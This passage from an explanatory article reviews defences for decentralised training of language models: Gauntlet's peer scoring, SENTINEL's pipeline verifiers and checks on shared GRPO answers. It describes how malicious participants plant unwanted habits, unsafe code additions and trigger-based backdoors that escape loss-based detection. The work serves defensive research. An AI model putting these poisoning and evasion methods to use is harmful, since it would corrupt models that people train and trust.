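where b is a small step size. If the loss falls from 2.500 to 2.498, the score is 0.002. A harmful update usually gets a negative score.

Scores vary widely between rounds, and scoring every peer would take too long. The validator therefore scores a few peers each round (five in the 2025 run) and ranks them only against one another. The ranking updates each peer's long-term rating, much as a tournament updates a chess player's rating.

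A peer could avoid work by copying another peer's upload, or by registering several times and sending the same update under each name. To discourage this, the validator assigns each peer its own data in every round and checks whether the peer's update helps more on that data than on a random sample. It keeps a running average of the results, counting +1 for yes and −1 for no. A peer that trained on its assigned data should average clearly above zero, while a copier gets about as many +1s as −1s and stays near zero. The peer's overall score is this average times its rating, so copying earns little even if the copied update is good.

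Checks that take less computation cover more peers in each round. The validator checks whether an upload arrived on time and in the right format, and compares a few of the peer's parameters with its own to see whether the peer has fallen behind. Each failure multiplies the running average by 0.75, so five failures cut it to about a quarter. The highest-scoring peers, 15 in the 2025 run, then contribute to the model with equal weight.

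The usual theory requires f < n/2 because the server cannot tell from the workers' messages which half of them is lying. But a validator with its own data can test both halves' updates and see which ones lower the loss. This matters in an open system, where one person might register more peers than all the honest participants together.

The drawback is that everyone has to trust the validator. Bittensor has several validators, each of which puts up a deposit that it can lose for misconduct, and the network combines their scores to decide payments. In the 2025 version, however, only the validator with the largest deposit supplied the list of selected peers and the saved models from which newcomers start. Lidin and colleagues chose this for simplicity and note that later versions could divide these tasks among validators.

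Participants also depend on whoever controls the network. Covenant AI left Bittensor in April 2026 and accused the network's co-founder Jacob Steeves of having far more control than its public image suggests. *Schwere Vorwürfe gegen Bittensor*, a report on the German cryptocurrency news site BTC-ECHO, notes that the accusation had not been independently confirmed.

Nobody seems to have proved anything about Gauntlet's resistance to attack. The 2025 paper contains no theorem, and it names two remaining weaknesses. Scoring may not detect every kind of malicious behaviour, and a peer in good standing can send a harmful message before its score falls. If the validator scores five of 25 active peers in each round, each peer is tested once every five rounds on average. The paper's simulation compared an ordinary peer with one that processed twice as much data and one that was three rounds behind,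 but it included no attacker.

A guarantee for a stricter version of Gauntlet would probably not be hard to prove. If every accepted update lowers the loss for a small enough step, so does their average, because the effects add up to first order. But the validator would have to score every update in every round, on samples large enough to make the scores reliable. Gauntlet avoids most of that work by relying on past ratings, but an attacker can earn good ratings by submitting honest updates.

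### When each machine holds only some layers

Few people own eight B200 GPUs. Pipeline parallelism lets smaller machines take part by dividing the model's layers into consecutive groups, called stages, and giving each machine one stage. Blagoev, Cox and colleagues (2025), in *Go With The Flow*, describe three phases of training:

1. In the forward pass, the first stage turns a batch of text into activations, the numbers that one layer passes to the next. Each stage processes the activations it receives and sends the results on, until the last stage computes the loss.
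2. In the backward pass, the last stage sends back the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations it received. Each earlier stage uses the gradient it receives to work out how its own parameters should change, then sends a gradient to the stage before it.
3. In the update phase, every stage changes its own parameters.

Several copies of the pipeline usually run in parallel on different text. Before each update, the machines that hold the same stage average their parameter gradients. A robust rule can replace that average, as in ordinary distributed training.

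Nothing similar works between stages. A machine in stage 5 needs the activations for the particular text it is processing, and the other copies of stage 4 are processing different texts, so the median of their activations is of no use to it. *Go With The Flow* presents a system that reroutes work when a machine crashes, but a machine that returns wrong numbers on time is a different problem.

An error in one stage also spreads to later stages and can grow along the way. Suppose each of three stages doubles its input, so that an input of 1 becomes 2, then 4, then 8. If the first machine sends 2.5 instead of 2, the final output is 10 instead of 8, so an error of 0.5 has grown to 2. If each stage magnifies errors by a factor of 1.5, ten stages magnify them about 58 times. The wrong output then affects the gradients that travel back through every stage.

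When a model is split into pipeline stages, a small share of attackers can defeat robust aggregation. For example, 128 machines could run eight copies of a 16-stage pipeline, with four attackers in the second stage, each in a different copy. The attackers corrupt the inputs of every later stage in half of the copies, so the honest machines there compute wrong gradients. A robust rule at stage 10 then receives four bad gradients out of eight, which is too many for any rule, although only 3% of the machines are malicious.

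### SENTINEL

The obvious defence is to have a second machine repeat every computation, but this halves the speed of training. In *SENTINEL*, Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026) propose checking whether messages look normal instead, which takes less computation. All of them work at Pluralis Research, which developed the method.

Every message between stages passes through a verifier node, which works as follows:

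1. It keeps a running average of the activations from each stage (with β = 0.9) and another of the gradients (with β = 0.8).
2. It measures how far each new message is from the running average in four ways: the average difference per entry, a Euclidean distance after standardising both vectors, the share of entries with the wrong sign, and a comparison of the two distributions of values.
3. It compares each distance with recent ones. If the middle half of recent distances lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and the median is 1, the basic rule flags anything below 0.7 or above 1.3. SENTINEL adjusts this range to keep false alarms rare.
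4. It excludes a worker after five violations, or at once if the deviation is extreme. A hundred clean steps in a row cancel one violation.

When a verifier flags a message, it notifies the verifiers of later stages so that they don't flag honest workers for inherited errors. In the backward pass, the affected machines receive the stored average gradient instead of the one computed from bad data.

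Memory of past messages was essential here, as it was against small persistent attacks on gradient averaging. When Dolatabadi and colleagues replaced the running average with the average of the current messages alone, 77% of the workers SENTINEL flagged were honest, and training largely failed.

The method depends on several assumptions:

- The verifiers are honest. In practice, the organiser would run them on cheap machines without GPUs.
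- The first and last stages are honest, because they handle the text and compute the loss.
- Only honest workers take part in a warm-up period, which lasted 1,000 of the 5,000 steps in the main experiments.
- Fewer than half of the workers in each stage are malicious.
- Workers are honest when they average parameter gradients within a stage, or a separate robust rule protects that step.

Dolatabadi and colleagues also prove a condition under which random assignment gives every stage an honest majority with high probability. But for the 8-by-16 arrangement in their main experiments, at a 5% failure probability, their formula allows no malicious workers. With 16 copies of the pipeline it allows 19 out of 256, and with 100 copies about a third.

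### What the convergence theorem covers

The main theorem concerns attackers who stay below the detection threshold τ. Let q be the share of malicious workers in a stage, A the factor by which later stages magnify an error, and Λ a limit on how fast the measured distance can change with the message. According to the theorem, undetected attackers can shift the gradient by at most

ζ = q/(1 + q) · A · τ/Λ.

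Training then reduces the average squared gradient norm to a floor proportional to ζ², plus a term for ordinary noise. This guarantee has the same form as those for gradient averaging, and a stricter threshold lowers the floor.

However, the proof has a gap. It shows that any small enough change to a message passes the test, but the theorem depends on the converse, that any larger change fails, which is not true in general. Suppose an honest activation is +1 or −1 equally often, so the running average is 0. A worker that sends −1 when the right answer is +1 is as far from the average as an honest worker would be. If the test measures only this distance, the false value passes however strict the threshold is.

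The argument can be repaired for a plain distance measure, because the error in a message is at most the message's distance from the running average plus the correct message's distance from that average. But the floor then depends partly on how much honest activations vary, and lowering τ can't remove that part. SENTINEL's other measures catch some errors that a distance measure misses, but none of them compares a message with the correct one for that text.

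### How well SENTINEL worked

In tests of single attacks on a model with 0.6 billion parameters, false activations were at least as dangerous as false gradients. Without protection, false activations raised the validation loss (the loss on text kept out of training) from 3.82 to as much as 11.8. With SENTINEL, the loss under these attacks never exceeded 3.85. SENTINEL completely missed four of the 12 attacks on gradients, but those four raised the loss only to between 3.89 and 3.99.

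The next table shows tests with a mixture of attacks. The attackers targeted both activations and gradients in the first row, and only activations in the other rows.

| Model | Malicious workers caught | Share of flagged workers that were malicious | Loss under attack | Loss without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 92% | 84% | 3.83 | 3.82 |
| Llama 4 type, 0.4 billion | 92% | 74% | 3.62 | 3.63 |
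| DeepSeek-V3 type, 1 billion | 97% | 95% | 3.42 | 3.39 |
| Llama 3 type, 4 billion | 69% | 95% | 3.71 | 3.67 |

The last row is the largest test, with 176 workers. SENTINEL missed nearly a third of the attackers there, although the loss rose by less than 0.05. The run was also too short to show much about damage that builds up slowly. At 5,000 steps of 96 sequences, it probably covered about half a billion tokens, compared with 1.1 trillion for Covenant-72B.

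Malicious workers can weaken SENTINEL by coordinating. Detection remained reliable when up to 60% of them attacked at once, but above that share SENTINEL flagged many more honest workers. Dolatabadi and colleagues also tested an attacker that knew how the verifiers work, and SENTINEL caught every malicious worker. That attack was strong enough to wreck unprotected training, so the result may not hold for an attacker that does damage more slowly.

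### Sharing written answers

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers often train it further by reinforcement learning. A popular method is group-relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. The model writes several answers, or completions, to the same question, and a program gives each one a reward, usually 1 if the final answer is correct and properly formatted and 0 otherwise. The advantage of answer i compares its reward rᵢ with the rest of the group:

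advantage = (rᵢ − average reward)/(standard deviation of the rewards).

If one of four answers is correct, the correct answer's advantage is 0.75/0.43 ≈ 1.73, and each wrong answer's is −0.58. Training makes every token of an answer more likely if the answer's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

In decentralised GRPO, each node generates some of the answers and shares them with all the others, because generating answers takes much of the training time and text is much smaller than a gradient. The nodes may split up the questions or all answer the same ones. Every node then computes the rewards and updates its own copy of the model using all the answers, so a false answer can directly influence every honest node's model.

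An honest node could compute a separate gradient from each participant's answers and combine these gradients with a robust rule. But robust rules limit the influence of unusual vectors, and here the unusual answers may be the most valuable ones. Early in training, a model may solve a hard problem only once in many attempts, and it learns from that rare success. Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *Hail to the Thief*, reject filtering by unusual rewards for this reason. (Ersoy works at Gensyn, as Blagoev did when they wrote the paper, and Gensyn develops decentralised training.)

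One study found that a malicious participant can teach honest participants' models unwanted habits without losing any reward. The reward depends on the final answer and the format, but the advantage calculated from it applies to every token, including those the scoring program never checks. In the study's main tests, a quarter of the participants were malicious and the models had 1.5 billion parameters.

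| Unwanted habit | Result without a defence | Token-probability check | Judge model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant text | nearly 100% of honest models' answers | stopped it | stopped it |
| A false arithmetic step | about 90% | missed it | stopped it only after about 50 rounds |
| Unsafe additions to computer code | over 50% | stopped it | stopped it |
| Needlessly long answers | more than double the normal length | missed it | missed it |

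The token-probability check requires all nodes to have the same model. A node runs each answer it receives through its own copy and rejects the answer if any token is not among the model's 50 most likely tokens at that point. The false arithmetic step passed the check, probably because the model sometimes makes such mistakes. The long answers also passed, because the model could have written them.

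The judge is a separate language model with 14 billion parameters that checks for errors and suspicious content. It works even when participants train different models, but it rejected about a quarter of the good solutions in a test set. A larger judge accepted nearly all the good solutions but missed 37% of the answers with irrelevant text, compared with about 4% for the smaller one. Blagoev and colleagues suggest limiting answer length to prevent the one habit that neither defence stopped. They did not test attackers who adapt to the defences.

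Exact recomputation would be a stronger check. If all nodes have the same model, publish their random seeds and get bit-for-bit identical results, any node can repeat another's work to see whether an answer is genuine. The random checks in min-max training use the same principle.

### Hidden behaviours

A poisoned answer can earn full reward, so a guarantee about the average reward would not rule it out. The same problem affects guarantees about loss in all three designs. Suppose a model has a backdoor, and its trigger appears in a fraction p of the inputs. The average loss is then

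(1 − p) · (loss on ordinary inputs) + p · (loss on inputs with the trigger).

If one in a million inputs contains the trigger and the loss on those inputs rises from 2 to 12, the average loss rises by only 0.00001. If the trigger never appears in the honest data, the average loss does not change. Even a method with no error floor could therefore produce a model with a backdoor.

The valley with a flat floor, ℓ(x, y) = ½x², shows why training may not correct the problem. Suppose y has no effect on ordinary inputs but controls the response to a trigger. Honest gradients then don't move y. If attackers can shift the aggregated gradient by 0.1 along y in every round, a step size of 0.01 moves y by 10 over 10,000 rounds without changing the loss. Large language models have so many parameters that they probably have many such directions.

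A bound on the distance to a unique best model would be much stronger, because it would also limit how far y can move. Theorems for strongly convex losses provide such a bound, but large neural networks do not satisfy the theorems' assumptions.

*Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues, 2026) tested a backdoor attack on pipeline parallelism. Gensyn employees co-wrote this study too. The attacker controlled one of the two middle stages in a four-stage pipeline, but not the training text, while the participants fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter model on conversations about finance. The attack is therefore possible even under SENTINEL's assumption that the first and last stages are honest.

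The validation loss hardly changed, and the model still learned its task. But when harmful requests contained the trigger, the share of safe responses fell from 80% to 6%. After further safety training, the attack still succeeded on about 60% of these requests. The test used a small model and a single copy of the pipeline, so it does not show whether honest copies of the same stage would have weakened or exposed the backdoor.

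Neither Gauntlet nor SENTINEL guarantees protection against backdoors. Gauntlet's score is an average loss on a random sample. If a backdoor's trigger appears in one text in a million, a sample of 1,000 texts has about a 0.1% chance of containing it. Dolatabadi and colleagues say backdoors are outside the scope of SENTINEL, which looks for workers that disrupt training.

Exact methods offer more protection because they check the computation instead of the loss. Draco recovers the exact sum of the gradients, so a backdoor can enter only through the training data. Random checks let some false updates through. Later honest gradients gradually undo the effect of those updates in a strongly convex problem, but not in directions where the loss is flat.
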